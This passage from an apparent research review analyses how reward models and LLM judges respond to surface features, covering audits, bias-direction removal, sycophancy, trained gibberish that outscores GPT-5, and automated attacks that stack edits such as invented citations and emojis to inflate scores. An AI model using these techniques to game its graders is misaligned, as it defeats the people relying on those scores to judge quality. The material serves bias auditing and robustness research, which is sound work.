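Even small searches find features that a conventional list might lack. *RewardExplainer* (2026) started from only 50 pairs of responses and identified six possible weaknesses in a 7-billion-parameter reward model. Two of these were preferences for prestigious language and for quantified uncertainty. Putting a number on a doubt may make an answer seem more credible without improving it.

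The search in *UNMASK* recovered length and formatting effects in RewardBench 2 without being set up to look for them. Most were counts or length thresholds, which a search over words and phrases cannot express. In the part of the benchmark that tests precise instructions, none of 95 candidate features was significant. *UNMASK* notes that there may be no surface signal there, or one that its features cannot describe. A third possibility is that several of the 95 features have real effects that are too small to reach significance individually.

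### Edits and correlations can disagree

An auditor who edits responses and one who studies unedited responses can reach opposite conclusions about the same feature. Suppose the second auditor simply measures how the score rises with feature i across ordinary responses. In the model used earlier, and writing ρᵢⱼ for the correlation between features i and j, the rise per standard deviation is

εᵢ + the sum of ρᵢⱼεⱼ over all other features j + the covariance of quality with feature i

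A perfect edit isolates the first term, the sensitivity. In the earlier example, where every pair of features has a correlation of 0.01, the sensitivity is 0.02, but the first two terms add up to about 0.10. The first auditor therefore passes every feature and the second rejects them all, even if quality is unrelated to the features.

Neither auditor has made a mistake. The edit shows how the judge responds to one feature alone, while the correlation is a better guide to how far an optimizer with a KL penalty will move the feature. However, the third term can make a judge that rewards quality look as if it rewards length. A joint test on a regression can give a false positive for the same reason.

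One way around this is to measure the sensitivities by editing and to estimate the correlations between features from their counts in ordinary responses. Multiplying the sensitivities by the correlations gives the first two terms without the third.

*RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) shows how the effect of one feature can be mistaken for that of another. The researchers added typos to film reviews that began with a vowel. A reward model penalises typos, but there is no obvious reason for a review's first letter to affect its score. As they added more typos, a simple comparison of these reviews with the rest showed a growing penalty for starting with a vowel.

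Editing did not fix this at first. When Reber and colleagues asked GPT-4o to change only the opening of a review, it also corrected the typos. One review's score rose from −7.6 to −5.6, and nearly all of that gain presumably came from the spelling. They solved this by rewriting each review twice, first to remove the feature and then to restore it, and comparing the two rewrites instead of using the original. Both rewrites have correct spelling, so the unintended change cancels out. With this method, the estimated effect of starting with a vowel stayed close to zero however many typos the originals contained.

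The method assumes that the unintended changes don't depend on whether the rewrite adds or removes the feature, and that their effect on the score and the feature's effect are additive. The second assumption is part of the first premise of the argument about small biases, that a judge's responses to different features add up.

On several leading reward models, the double rewrite gave much smaller effects for length than the simple comparison. Reber and colleagues suggest that reported length bias may be largely an artifact of correlation. That probably goes too far for judges in general. When Lai and colleagues had a model lengthen the wrong answers from an average of 183 to 375 tokens, the error rate of a prompted Llama 3.1 8B judge rose from 25% to 59%. The two results are not directly comparable, because Lai and colleagues' rewrites also changed the wording, and they tested prompted judges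 rather than reward models.

### Measuring a reward model exactly

A reward model gives the same response the same score every time, apart from small numerical differences, so an auditor could edit enough responses to measure each sensitivity almost exactly. Statistical power then mostly stops mattering for listed features on a fixed kind of prompt. With 250,000 edited responses per feature, the standard error in the earlier example falls to 0.001, and a sensitivity of 0.02 is unmistakable. Prompted judges that return only verdicts, or whose answers vary between runs, take more work to measure.

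Even precise measurements help only if the auditor adds them up instead of comparing each one with the 0.05 threshold. They also don't cover features that nobody thought to edit. They describe the judge only on the responses the auditor used, and no test on fixed data can certify a correction.

Measuring a judge's sensitivity to a feature precisely also doesn't show how much sensitivity is warranted. Only evidence about people's preferences can show that. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) edited answers to add one of five features, and asked people and judges which version they preferred. Reward models chose the version with lists or similar structure 89.5% of the time, but people chose it about as often, and the reward models disagreed with the human majority on only about 15% of these pairs. For vague answers and answers full of jargon, they disagreed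 on more than half. An auditor who looked only at the reward models' preferences would have worried most about structure, the feature on which the reward models agreed most with people.

Bharadwaj and colleagues collected three human judgments on each of 100 pairs per feature. With 100 pairs, the standard error of a preference rate is about 5 percentage points, small enough to detect large disagreements like these. But a sensitivity of 0.02 raises the chance that a judge prefers a response from 50% to only 50.5%. To find out whether people share a preference that small, an auditor would need a standard error of about a quarter of a percentage point. That takes 40,000 independent human comparisons for one feature, or 16 million for 400 features tested separately. A language model can replace the human judges at much lower cost, as Claude did for Wang and colleagues, but the audit then cannot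 detect any bias that it shares with the judge being audited.

Weak effects are therefore hard to detect individually in the human data too, and a joint test again has the advantage. So in the earlier example of a reward model with 2,500 coefficients, 40,000 fresh human comparisons could be enough to detect that the judge has errors but not to locate them. Measured in standard errors, the squared gaps between the judge's coefficients and the new estimates add up to about 5,000. Sampling error in the new data alone would produce a total of about 2,500, with a standard deviation of 71.

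## Whether real reward models add features up

The first premise of the argument about small biases is that a judge's score is roughly additive in surface features, so that bullets and bold type together raise the score by about the sum of what each adds alone. A score can also be additive in two other senses. It can be a weighted sum of the numbers in the last hidden state, but this does not guarantee that the effects of surface features add. It can also build up steadily along the text, with every token contributing a share, but the effects of surface features can add without this.

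### What the output layer guarantees

If a reward model ends in a linear layer, its score is a weighted sum of the entries of its last hidden state. A prompted judge that compares the probabilities of "A" and "B" as the next token works similarly, because the logarithm of their ratio is also a weighted sum of those entries.

Whether bullets and bold type add is a separate question. Suppose an auditor scores the same answer with both, with each alone and with neither. The amount by which the joint effect differs from the sum of the separate effects is

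w · (h_both − h_bullets − h_bold + h_neither)

The output layer passes this quantity on unchanged. It is zero only if adding bullets makes the layers below shift the hidden state by the same amount whether or not the answer has bold type, and the architecture doesn't guarantee this.

In *reward-lens*, a software library for examining reward models, Nadaf (2026) points out two complications. ArmoRM, an 8-billion-parameter reward model, computes 19 separate scores and mixes them with weights that depend on the prompt, so it has no single list of weights w. The second complication is more common, because most language models normalise the hidden state just before the output layer, rescaling it to a fixed length. The score then depends on the direction of the state and has a ceiling. If the state has length 1 and is perpendicular to the weights, a push of 0.1 along the weights raises the score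 by 0.0995 in suitable units, almost exactly in proportion. A push ten times as large raises it only 7.1 times as much.

Nadaf also shows that an exact sum can reveal little about causes. Apart from normalisation, the last hidden state is the sum of what each part of the network adds to it, so the score splits into one term per part. For one pair of responses, the last feed-forward block of a Skywork reward model had the largest term, 5.60 points. Replacing that block's activity with its activity on the rejected response had almost no effect. Doing the same to the first feed-forward block changed the score by 30.31 points, though its own term was unremarkable, because every later layer builds on its output. Across three pairs, the rank correlation between a part's term and its causal effect averaged −0.26 for the Skywork model and −0.03 for ArmoRM. Three pairs per model are too few for a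 general estimate, but they show that a part's term and its causal effect can differ greatly.

Nadaf added directions for six concepts, including agreement and verbosity, to the Skywork model's internal state in varying amounts, and the score changed linearly with the amount added. For all six, the slope was about 2.9 times the overlap between the concept's direction and the output weights. This pattern is expected if the directions entered close to the output layer, where a linear response is nearly guaranteed. The result is therefore weak evidence that the effects of text edits add up, because those edits have to pass through every layer.

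### Removing a bias as a single direction

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, test whether particular biases act as separate terms in the last layer. They studied five reward models: three from the Skywork-V2 family, one from the Allen Institute for AI (AllenAI) and an older one built on DeBERTa, a small language model. For each bias they collected texts with and without the feature and averaged the last hidden states of each group. The difference between the two averages, scaled to length 1, is the bias direction p. They then removed that direction from every hidden state:

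h_new = h − (p · h)p

If the output layer is linear, this is equivalent to leaving the hidden state h unchanged and replacing the weights w with w − (w · p)p. The method therefore subtracts (w · p)(p · h) from every text's score, so it can work well only if the bias is close to a term of that form.

Fein and colleagues tested for length bias using school mathematics problems. Each problem had a wrong answer (about 184 words on average), a correct answer (171 words) and a wordier version of the correct answer (477 words). The table shows the percentage of problems on which each reward model scored the correct answer above the wrong one.

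| Reward model | Concise, before removal | Concise, after | Wordy, before removal | Wordy, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5 | 45.8 | 83.7 | 46.6 |
| Skywork Qwen 0.6B | 79.3 | 78.9 | 67.5 | 75.9 |
| Skywork Qwen 8B | 84.9 | 84.5 | 71.0 | 81.4 |
| AllenAI Llama 8B | 81.2 | 81.9 | 56.2 | 75.5 |
| Skywork Llama 8B | 75.2 | 75.3 | 67.7 | 69.8 |

The DeBERTa model could not tell right answers from wrong ones and favored the longer text. The four newer models penalized wordiness, probably because their developers had selected training data to counter the older bias. Removing one direction closed most of the gap in four of the five models, whether the model favored or penalized length. It closed only about a quarter of the gap in the top-ranked Skywork Llama model.

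The method worked best on expressions of uncertainty. Starting a correct answer with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" lowered the reward models' accuracy by 22.6 percentage points on average. After the bias was removed, the loss was between −3.6 and 1.8 points. On a test of general knowledge, the Skywork Llama model had originally scored the direct version of a correct answer above the hedged one at least 98% of the time, whether or not it could identify the correct answer itself. After the correction, it did so 65% of the time when it could identify the answer and 34% of the time when it could not. The constant penalty for hedging had hidden a sensible pattern, in which the effect of hedging on the score depended on whether the model could identify the correct answer.

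Results for position bias were mixed. Fein and colleagues moved the correct option between positions A and D in multiple-choice questions and measured how much accuracy varied. On mathematics questions, the standard deviation of accuracy fell from 27.7 to 4.3 points for the DeBERTa model, but only from 10.8 to 7.9 for the AllenAI model, and was essentially unchanged for Skywork Llama (7.6 before, 7.7 after).

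Removing all the bias directions together lowered average accuracy on RewardBench 2 only slightly, from 70.1% to 69.3%. The benefit outside the original tests was also small. When the reward models picked the best of 64 answers to new mathematics problems, removing the length direction raised average accuracy from 62.1% to 62.8%. The DeBERTa model accounts for that entire gain, since accuracy changed by 0.2 points or less for the other four.

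The same data can be used to check whether the biases are separate. One Skywork model scored preferred responses on RewardBench 2 an average of 20.2 points higher than rejected ones. Removing the position directions reduced this lead by 8.4 points, removing uncertainty reduced it by 15.0, and removing length reduced it by 0.4. If these reductions added up, removing all three would have left a lead of −3.5 points, but the actual lead was 5.0. Because the removal happens just before a linear layer, the discrepancy must come from overlap between the bias directions, which means that biases with different names can be partly the same.

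### Biases that resist removal

This method did not fix sycophancy. Fein and colleagues added a suggested answer to each question and kept only questions that the reward model answered correctly without help. When the suggestion was wrong, the models favored agreeing with it in 24% to 63% of cases. Removing the direction for agreement often reduced this, but it also reduced agreement with users who were right. On one set of questions, Skywork Qwen 8B's agreement with wrong suggestions fell from 36.5% to 16.0%. Its agreement with correct suggestions, on questions it would otherwise have got wrong, fell from 57.0% to 16.8%. The AllenAI model did worse on mathematics, where agreement with wrong suggestions rose from 75.6% to 88.7% and agreement with correct ones fell from 96.3% to 27.6%.

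A fixed term can raise or lower the score for agreement, but only by the same rule for every user. Agreement is desirable only when the user is right, so a good judge has to respond to the combination of agreement and correctness. If the model lacks that combination, subtracting a direction cannot add it. Whether an answer endorses a false claim is a matter of content rather than surface features, so this result shows a limit of linear correction more than a failure of the additive model for surface features.

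Of the biases Fein and colleagues studied, sensitivity to a language model's style most resembles a sum of small sensitivities, because a style presumably consists of many small habits of wording and layout. They measured how much more probable each of 4,800 responses was under a given language model than under nine others, then correlated this measure with the reward. The correlations averaged 0.08 to 0.12 in absolute value, and the strongest was 0.37.

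Fein and colleagues class both style and sycophancy as too complex for a linear fix. Their evidence comes from repeated projection, in which they trained a linear classifier to separate two groups of texts by their last hidden states, removed the direction it used, and trained another. The table gives the range, across the five reward models, of a standard measure of separation on which 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

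| Bias | First classifier | After removing one direction |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.84–1.00 | 0.51–0.77 |
| Uncertainty | 0.81–1.00 | 0.52–0.56 |
| Position | 0.64–0.94 | 0.51–0.54 |
| Style | 0.66–0.85 | 0.53–0.62 |
| Sycophancy | 0.49–0.77 | 0.38–0.53 |

Uncertainty and position each occupy roughly one direction by this test. Length does too in some models, but in the smallest Skywork model a second classifier still reached 0.77, so length occupies several directions there. For sycophancy, the first classifier could barely separate agreement with wrong claims from agreement with right ones in most of the models, which explains why no single direction removes only the harmful kind.

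Style is a less clear case than the classification suggests. Its separation after one removal is about as low as that for uncertainty, and lower than that for length in three of the five models. Style differs because linear classifiers separated it less well before any removal. That could mean that the reward models combine stylistic cues nonlinearly, or only that the cues are faint.

### Scores along the text

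Any reward model's score can be written as a sum over tokens by scoring the first token alone, then the first two, and so on, and adding up the changes. The claim that scores build up along the text is stronger than this identity. It also requires that the partial scores are meaningful and that similar passages contribute similar amounts.

Standard training gives no reason to expect a reward model to add features up, because it uses only the score at the final token. *A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* (Rashid, Wu and colleagues, 2024) proves that a reward model trained on complete responses can give partial ones any score. For example, a model that gave zero to every unfinished response and the right score to every finished one would fit the training data perfectly.

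Real reward models behave somewhat like that. Nikulkov (2026), in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, trained reward models from seven language models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. They picked the preferred response 84% to 94% of the time when scoring complete responses, but only 48% to 60% of the time when scoring the first half of each. In the model based on Llama 3.1 8B, the score typically changed by about 3 points from one token to the next, almost as much as the typical 3.7-point gap between a partial score and the final one. Nikulkov then added two terms to the training objective to make partial scores predict the final score. Accuracy at the halfway point rose to as much as 88.9%, and accuracy on complete responses barely changed. This suggests that the first half of a response contains plenty of evidence about its quality, but ordinary training doesn't make the partial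 score reflect it.

*InCo-DPO* (2025) seems to find the opposite, reporting a correlation of 0.81 between ArmoRM's scores for the first 100 tokens of a response and for the whole response. But some responses were shorter than 100 tokens, so their two scores came from the same text. The correlation also appears to pool responses to different prompts, and some prompts may lead to high scores whatever the response. Nikulkov compared two responses to the same prompt, which is a harder test and closer to what happens during optimization.

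Tokens also don't have fixed values that a reward model could add up. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) had ten reward models score every token in their vocabularies (up to 256,000) as a one-word answer to a question about the greatest thing ever. The models distinguished more finely among positive words than among negative ones, but the pattern reversed when the question had a negative slant. The difference in score between two words therefore depends on the question, as it should for words that carry the content of an answer.

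### Gibberish that outscores GPT-5

The most extreme scores come from *Beyond Semantic Manipulation* (Zhang, Huo and colleagues, 2026), an attack study. It used reinforcement learning to train language models to raise a reward model's score, whether or not the output was readable. The reward model scored the tokens directly, without the usual step of turning them into text first, so the search covered token sequences that no ordinary writer or language model would produce. The study attacked two Skywork reward models, ranked first and sixth on RewardBench 2, and tested the results on 100 new prompts.

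For the top-ranked model, the trained gibberish scored 33.6 on average, compared with 17.5 for GPT-5's answers and −3.4 for random tokens. For the other model, the averages were 16.9, 8.1 and −7.9, in the same order. With both models, the gibberish beat the GPT-5 answer 98% of the time. The gibberish consisted of repeated fragments of several languages, pieces of code and reserved tokens that have no meaning in text.

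Random tokens and trained gibberish are equally worthless as answers, so the 37-point difference between them for the top-ranked model is entirely due to exploitability. Image classifiers show a similar contrast between random noise and a deliberate attack. A search can find meaningless input that raises the score, even though being meaningless does not raise it. A sum of many small token effects would be a natural explanation, particularly because the gibberish is so repetitive.

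Zhang and colleagues tested how the score depends on length by cutting the gibberish off at intervals of 256 tokens. Both reward models gave low or negative scores to anything shorter than 1,024 tokens. The top-ranked model's score was still only about 7 at 1,792 tokens, then jumped above 30 at the full 2,048, so the last eighth of the text added more than three times as much as everything before it. Equal contributions from each repetition cannot produce this curve. Starting from zero, they would raise the top-ranked model's score by about 4 points per interval, to about 29 at 1,792 tokens.

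Zhang and colleagues conclude that the attack exploits a failure in which certain patterns trigger extreme scores only once the sequence is long enough. That would be a strong example of a combination mattering more than its parts, but the jump has other possible explanations.

One possible explanation is that reward models never learn to score partial responses, such as ones that are cut off. Nikulkov's results show that scores for partial responses are close to useless even for ordinary answers. But this alone would make scores erratic, rather than low until a peak at the very end.

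The training procedure could explain the peak. Responses were limited to 2,048 tokens, and the attacking model received a score only for each whole response. If most of its responses ran to the limit, training optimized the score only at that length. The high score might depend on the last few tokens, where the reward model computes its score, and every cut would remove them. The gibberish looks repetitive, which is evidence against a special ending but doesn't rule one out. Steps of 256 tokens are too coarse to show whether the score rose gradually over the last stretch or jumped at the final token.

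To help separate these explanations, researchers could train an attacker with a limit of 1,024 tokens. If its gibberish also reached a score of 30, length would not be the cause. They could also score the last 256 tokens alone, or attach them to an ordinary answer. Until then, the truncation test is good evidence against the score building up steadily along the text, but weak evidence about how surface features combine. A judge could add up the effects of bullets and bold words perfectly at the end of a response, and its scores for partial responses could still be noise.

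### Small changes and large ones

There is less direct evidence on how surface features combine. Weon and Kang found that comments and docstrings raised the scores of buggy programs nearly twice as much as those of correct ones, so a single figure for their effect is only an average across programs.

*Can You Trick the Grader?* (2025) tested pairs of seven persuasion techniques, such as appeals to authority or to a majority, on prompted language-model judges. The five strongest pairs raised scores by 4% to 11% across six benchmarks, most of them in mathematics. According to the paper, two techniques together can have more than three times the effect of one. Addition alone can produce that ratio if one technique is more than twice as strong as the other and the pair is compared with the weaker one.

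The most careful measurements come from language models that are not judges. In *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, Ma, Mei and Sala (2026) took the 16 most active sparse-autoencoder features on each prompt, removed random subsets of them and measured the effect on a behavior such as choosing the right verb form. They then tested how well the sum of the individual features' effects predicted the effects of removing new subsets. For verb agreement in one model, the sum left only 2.2% of the variation unexplained. This rose to 12.0% when they described the same part of the hidden state with arbitrary directions instead of learned features, so additivity also depends on choosing suitable features.

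Across 18 combinations of model and behavior, the sum's predicted ranking had an average correlation of 0.98 with the actual ranking, and including the effects of pairs raised this to 1.00. Halving the size of the removals made the sum more accurate in eight of nine settings. But when Ma and colleagues used combinations of features to steer a model's answers to difficult exam questions, the correlation for the sum was only 0.59, and including pairs raised it to 0.78.

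Even 2% can matter a great deal when there are many features. Return to the judge with 400 independent surface features and a sensitivity of 0.02 points to each. Suppose that every pair of features also has a joint effect, equal to a small constant γ times the product of the two features' values, and that these joint effects make up 2% of the variance of the bias term on ordinary responses. There are 79,800 pairs, so γ is only about 0.0002 points. If an optimizer moves every feature by t standard deviations, the average gain is

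8t + 16t² if every joint effect is positive

8t − 16t² if every joint effect is negative

An optimizer with 2 nats that moves each feature by a tenth of a standard deviation gains 0.96 points if the joint effects are positive and 0.64 if they are negative, both reasonably close to the 0.80 that simple addition predicts. At one standard deviation per feature, simple addition predicts a gain of 8 points, but the gain is 24 with positive joint effects, and the score falls by 8 with negative ones. With negative joint effects, moving all features equally can gain at most about 1 point, at a quarter of a standard deviation each. Joint effects with random signs mostly cancel, so the gain at one standard deviation stays near 8.

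Adding up sensitivities is therefore a fair approximation for best-of-n selection with modest n and for lightly optimized models, because both produce responses close to those on which an auditor measured the sensitivities. For a heavily optimized model, or for text found by unrestricted search, the sum may be too high or too low. An auditor cannot tell which by testing features one at a time, and joint effects of 0.0002 points are far too small to measure pair by pair. The auditor would have to change many features together and compare the change in score with the sum.

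## Whether combined surface edits gain more than single ones

The argument's fourth premise is that an optimizer can move many surface features together, each in the direction that raises the score. Yang, Hooi and colleagues (2026) come closest to testing this in *Turning Bias into Bugs*. They let an automated attacker combine stylistic edits and found that the combined edits usually gained more than plain rewriting. But some of the edits probably have large effects on their own, so the results are better evidence about combining biases in general than about combining small ones.

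### Stylistic edits over 25 rounds

The attack starts from an answer written by GPT-4.1-mini. In each round, the attacker picks one of eight edits, a small language model applies it, and the judge scores the new version. The edits include added length, Markdown, emojis, a cheerful tone and an invented citation. The attacker keeps the three highest-scoring versions and edits one of them next, so successful edits can accumulate. The attacker sees the judge's scores but not its inner workings. The outcome is the highest score any version received over 25 rounds.

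Yang and colleagues compared four ways of changing the answer. The adaptive method learns from earlier rounds which edit from a set is likely to help a given answer. Another method picks edits from that set at random. The third rewrites the answer for clarity and fluency in every round, and the fourth does so only once. The judges were o3-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 3.3 70B, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 235B. The table shows the average gains on factual questions from two chatbot benchmarks, AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard. In the comparisons, the judge chose between the answer and one by GPT-4o.

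| Benchmark and scale | One rewrite | Repeated rewriting | Random edits | Adaptive edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval, scores from 1 to 9 | 1.38 | 1.86 | 2.73 | 2.85 |
| AlpacaEval, comparisons from −1 to 1 | 0.44 | 0.63 | 1.02 | 1.11 |
| Arena-Hard, scores from 1 to 9 | 2.17 | 3.02 | 3.70 | 3.82 |
| Arena-Hard, comparisons from −2 to 2 | 0.90 | 1.33 | 1.30 | 1.49 |

On the AlpacaEval scores, having a varied set of edits mattered much more than choosing among them adaptively. Random edits gained 0.87 points more than repeated rewriting, and adaptive choice added only another 0.12. Random choice does nearly as well because in 25 rounds it tries each of the eight edits about three times, and the attacker can discard the result of any bad edit.

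Varying the edits did not always gain more than repeated rewriting. In the Arena-Hard comparisons, random edits gained slightly less (1.30 against 1.33), although on subjective questions in the same format they gained clearly more (1.46 against 1.03). Gains also differed greatly between judges. In a separate test on automated peer review, the adaptive attack raised Gemini's average score from 5.28 to 7.44 but o3-mini's only from 7.43 to 7.67. With o3-mini, random edits and repeated rewriting both ended at 7.53.

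The nine-point scale limits how well these scores can show whether the effects of separate edits add up. Across all AlpacaEval questions, the adaptive attack raised the average score from 6.35 to 8.55, which is 83% of the possible increase. When answers already score that close to the maximum, another useful edit can barely raise the score.

### How much of the gain is real

Keeping the best of 25 scores inflates the gain if the judge's scores vary by chance. If repeated scores for the same answer have a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the best of 25 is about 1 point above the average, even if no edit has any effect. The single rewrite is scored only once, so its gain isn't inflated this way. A standard deviation of 0.25 would be enough to explain the whole difference between one rewrite and repeated rewriting on AlpacaEval.

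Random edits and repeated rewriting both keep the best of 25 scores, so that comparison is fairer. But eight different edits probably produce more varied answers than repeating the same rewrite, and the best score in a more varied set tends to be higher even if the averages are equal. If the scores had a standard deviation of 0.7 points among the edited answers and 0.3 among the rewritten ones, this difference in spread alone would produce a gap of about 0.8, close to the 0.87 observed. Some of the gap could be a real effect on the judge, but that effect could come from a single lucky edit rather than several acting together.

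Some edits also change more than style. Yang and colleagues had GPT-5 rate how well each edit preserved the meaning, on a scale from −1 to 1. Added length and bullet points scored 1.00, the cheerful tone 0.89 and the invented citation 0.72. An invented citation is a false statement, and another edit claims that other people rated the answer highly, so neither is a surface feature in the sense used here. Still, the attack's advantage over repeated rewriting did not come from changing the original more. On Arena-Hard, a standard measure of similarity between the first and last versions averaged 0.91 for adaptive edits and 0.80 for repeated rewriting.

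Better content probably explains little of the gain. Yang and colleagues also had a language model strip the style from every answer before the judge saw it. On Arena-Hard, the attacked answers fell from 8.50 to 5.51 and the originals from 6.09 to 5.45, so the lead shrank from 2.41 points to 0.06. On AlpacaEval it shrank from 2.20 to 0.38. If the attack had made the answers more correct or complete, more of the lead should have remained, unless the stripping also removed substance. However, the judge scored the stripped answers afresh, so the test cannot separate the effect of style from luck in the earlier scores.

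### Different judges, different weaknesses

To see what each judge rewarded, Yang and colleagues fitted a regression that predicts the change in score from the changes in 18 stylistic features. The regression has the same form as the additive model of small biases. All five judges rewarded length and italics. The coefficient for special characters was about 0.25 for Gemini and Qwen3 but negative for o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1. These coefficients are less reliable than those from a controlled audit, because every edit changed several features at once and the attacker chose which versions to develop further.

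If judges have opposite preferences, an answer tailored to one should do less well with another. Yang and colleagues tested the winning answers on the other judges, and most of the successes did not carry over. Scores that were high by chance would not carry over either, so low transfer is only partial evidence that the judges have different biases. Answers optimized against Qwen3 worked relatively well on other judges, but answers optimized against other judges did poorly on Qwen3. Yang and colleagues suggest that other models may have picked up Qwen3's preferences by training on its outputs.

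The attack's gain fell from 3.11 to 1.77 points when the wording of the judge's instruction varied at random among three paraphrases. The attacker must therefore have relied partly on reactions that a judge shows only under a particular wording.

The attack still worked under style control, which uses a regression to estimate how much surface features contribute to a result and then removes that contribution. LMSYS fitted such a regression to Chatbot Arena votes, and Yang and colleagues applied the idea to judge scores. On AlpacaEval, the attacked answers led the originals by 2.19 points both before and after the correction. A nonlinear version with all 18 features left a lead of 2.16. On Arena-Hard, the first version reduced the lead from 2.41 to 2.19, and the nonlinear version reduced it to 2.17.

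Yang and colleagues conclude that the attack exploits subtler biases than such features can capture. That may be right, since a claim that other people liked an answer hardly affects a count of headers. But the correction may also have failed because it predicts the scores of answers to many different questions, and most of the variation in those scores may reflect how well the model answered each question. The regression on 18 features instead predicts changes from one starting answer, and it shows clear effects of style. So the correction's failure is weak evidence about whether surface features caused the gain.

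### The sizes of known biases

Whether a judge's small biases matter depends partly on how large its other biases are. Lukassen and colleagues compiled the most recent catalogue, testing one cue at a time. The table gives the range across their five language-model judges from 2026.

| Cue | Verdicts changed per 100, beyond chance |
|---|---|
| Emotional tone on either answer | 29 to 38 |
| Invented citation on the better answer | 26 to 35 |
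| Invented citation on the worse answer | 9 to 32 |
| Padding on the better answer | 10 to 19 |
| Padding on the worse answer | 0 to 3 |
| Irrelevant detail about one assistant | 1 to 7 |
| Claimed majority for the worse answer | 1 to 6 |
| Answers in the opposite order | 1 to 6 |
| Names of well-known models | 1 to 6 |
| Note about one assistant's identity | 0 to 2 |
| Neutral note | −1 to 2 |

These judges mostly penalized the cues at the top of the table. When the better answer had an emotional tone, the median judge's accuracy fell from 97% to 30%. Part of that drop may be justified, because an emotional rewrite can also make an explanation less clear. These judges penalized padding, whereas Yang and colleagues' judges all rewarded length. Position bias has changed as well. Reversing the order of the answers changed 37% of GPT-3.5 Turbo's verdicts. A list of biases measured on one generation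 of judges can therefore mislead someone auditing the next generation.

*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) measured bias from formatting, which was not among those cues, in April 2026. It used pairs of answers with the same content, so the correct verdict was a tie. The bias score is the share of verdicts for the answer with the tested feature minus the share for the other answer. It runs from −1 to 1, and zero means no preference.

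| Judge | Markdown over plain prose | Longer over shorter |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.76 | 0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.72 | 0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.68 | −0.12 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| GPT-4o | 0.10 | −0.04 |

Position bias was at most 0.04 for all five judges. The figures for Llama contradict Soumik's claim that style bias exceeds length bias in every model. Two human annotators preferred the Markdown version in 57% of 30 pairs, while every judge except GPT-4o preferred it in 73% to 97% of them.

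Tests on equal answers can make a bias look larger than it is, because even a slight preference can decide the verdict. Soumik's judges could declare a tie, but a reward model almost never gives two answers exactly the same score. *From Lists to Emojis* took 200 answers with each of several formats and removed only the format. Four of seven preference models scored the version with bold type higher in 95.5% to 99.25% of pairs. The bold version would win every such pair even if a reward model added just 0.01 points for bold. The percentages therefore show how consistently the models prefer bold type, not how strongly.

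Zhou and colleagues tested a longer list of 12 biases and found that even strong judges, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and a leading Skywork reward model, were still highly susceptible to several. Lamparth and colleagues add other reward model biases, including overconfidence and a preference for particular prefixes.

### A few large biases or many small ones

These sizes support a rival view, that a few large biases account for most of the effect and the many small ones hardly matter. If that view is right, auditing one feature at a time will find nearly everything worth fixing.

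Some surface features can have much larger effects than others, at least in human votes. In Chatbot Arena's 2024 style-control analysis, the coefficient for length was about ten times the average of those for lists, headers and bold type. Suppose a judge had the same coefficients, and they measured its sensitivity to independent features. An optimizer that could move every feature by the same amount would need about ten of the smaller features to match the effect of length. Under a KL budget, where contributions combine as squares, it would need about 100, or about 63 if every pair of small features had a correlation of 0.01. The argument about small biases therefore depends on a judge having dozens of weak sensitivities for each strong one, and nobody has counted them.

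The design of Yang and colleagues' experiment favors large biases. An attacker with eight edits and 25 rounds resembles a reviser who can make only a limited number of changes and so gains most from the judge's largest sensitivities. Training against a judge, however, can shift hundreds of features slightly at once. A few large biases could therefore explain most of such an attack's gains even if many small ones mattered more in training.

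Low transfer between judges is slight evidence against the simplest version of the rival view, that length produced most of the gain. All five judges rewarded length, so answers that won mainly by being longer should have scored well with the other judges too. Large biases could still have produced most of the gain if they differed between judges, as the preferences for special characters did.

Whether a judge has one large bias or several small ones also depends on how an auditor divides up the features. Soumik's Markdown versions could differ from plain prose in headers, lists and bold type at once, so a score of 0.76 may be the sum of several weaker preferences. The same question applies to a judge's hidden state, where *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) reports that scoring bias concentrates along one direction. If many cues push the state along that direction, each could be weak while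 their effects add up, and an auditor could describe the result equally well as one large bias or many small ones.

*From Lists to Emojis* provides some evidence from training. It removed all examples with lists or bold type from a preference dataset and trained a reward model on the rest. In the test on otherwise identical answers, this model preferred lists 51% of the time, indistinguishable from no preference with 200 pairs, and bold type 57.5% of the time. Yet a language model trained with this reward model's rankings used both formats more than before. An auditor who tested only lists would have passed the judge. Lists could have increased without any hidden sensitivity to them, because they may tend to occur with bold type, length or quality.

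They also trained reward models to prefer particular formats by adding small numbers of biased examples. A reward model that learned to prefer both lists and bold type preferred each (80% and 83%) about as strongly as models that learned only one of the preferences (79.5% and 88%). A language model trained with this reward model used both formats more than one trained with the unmodified reward model. An optimizer can therefore exploit two biases together, as the fourth premise requires, but these two were large enough for any audit to catch.

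### The missing experiment

A direct test of the argument would take features that each have a negligible effect on a judge, change them all together, and compare the joint gain with the sum of the separate effects. A search of preprints found no such study, though one may exist. *Can You Trick the Grader?* comes close by testing pairs of persuasion techniques, but it tested the pairs on only one judge and reports only the ten most effective of the 21. An appeal to consistency, the technique with the largest effect on its own, was also part of the most effective pairs, as one would expect if large biases dominate.

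A better test could combine six cues that Lukassen and colleagues have already tried on GPT-6.1 Sol: the order of the answers, the names of well-known models, a claimed majority, an irrelevant detail, an identity note and a neutral note. Each cue changed between 0 and 3 verdicts in 100. If their effects added up, all six together would change about 8 in 100.

Combined cues could change many more verdicts than the same cues do separately, because a verdict changes only when the total added score exceeds the better answer's lead. Suppose each cue adds 0.1 points to the worse answer's score and the better answer always leads by at least 0.3. One cue alone changes no verdicts, but five together add 0.5 points and overturn every lead smaller than that. Testing each cue separately could therefore show no changed verdicts even for a judge that is easy to fool. The joint effect could also be smaller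 than the sum if the cues interfere with one another, for example if many irrelevant notes together led the judge to lower the answer's score.

### An analogy from training

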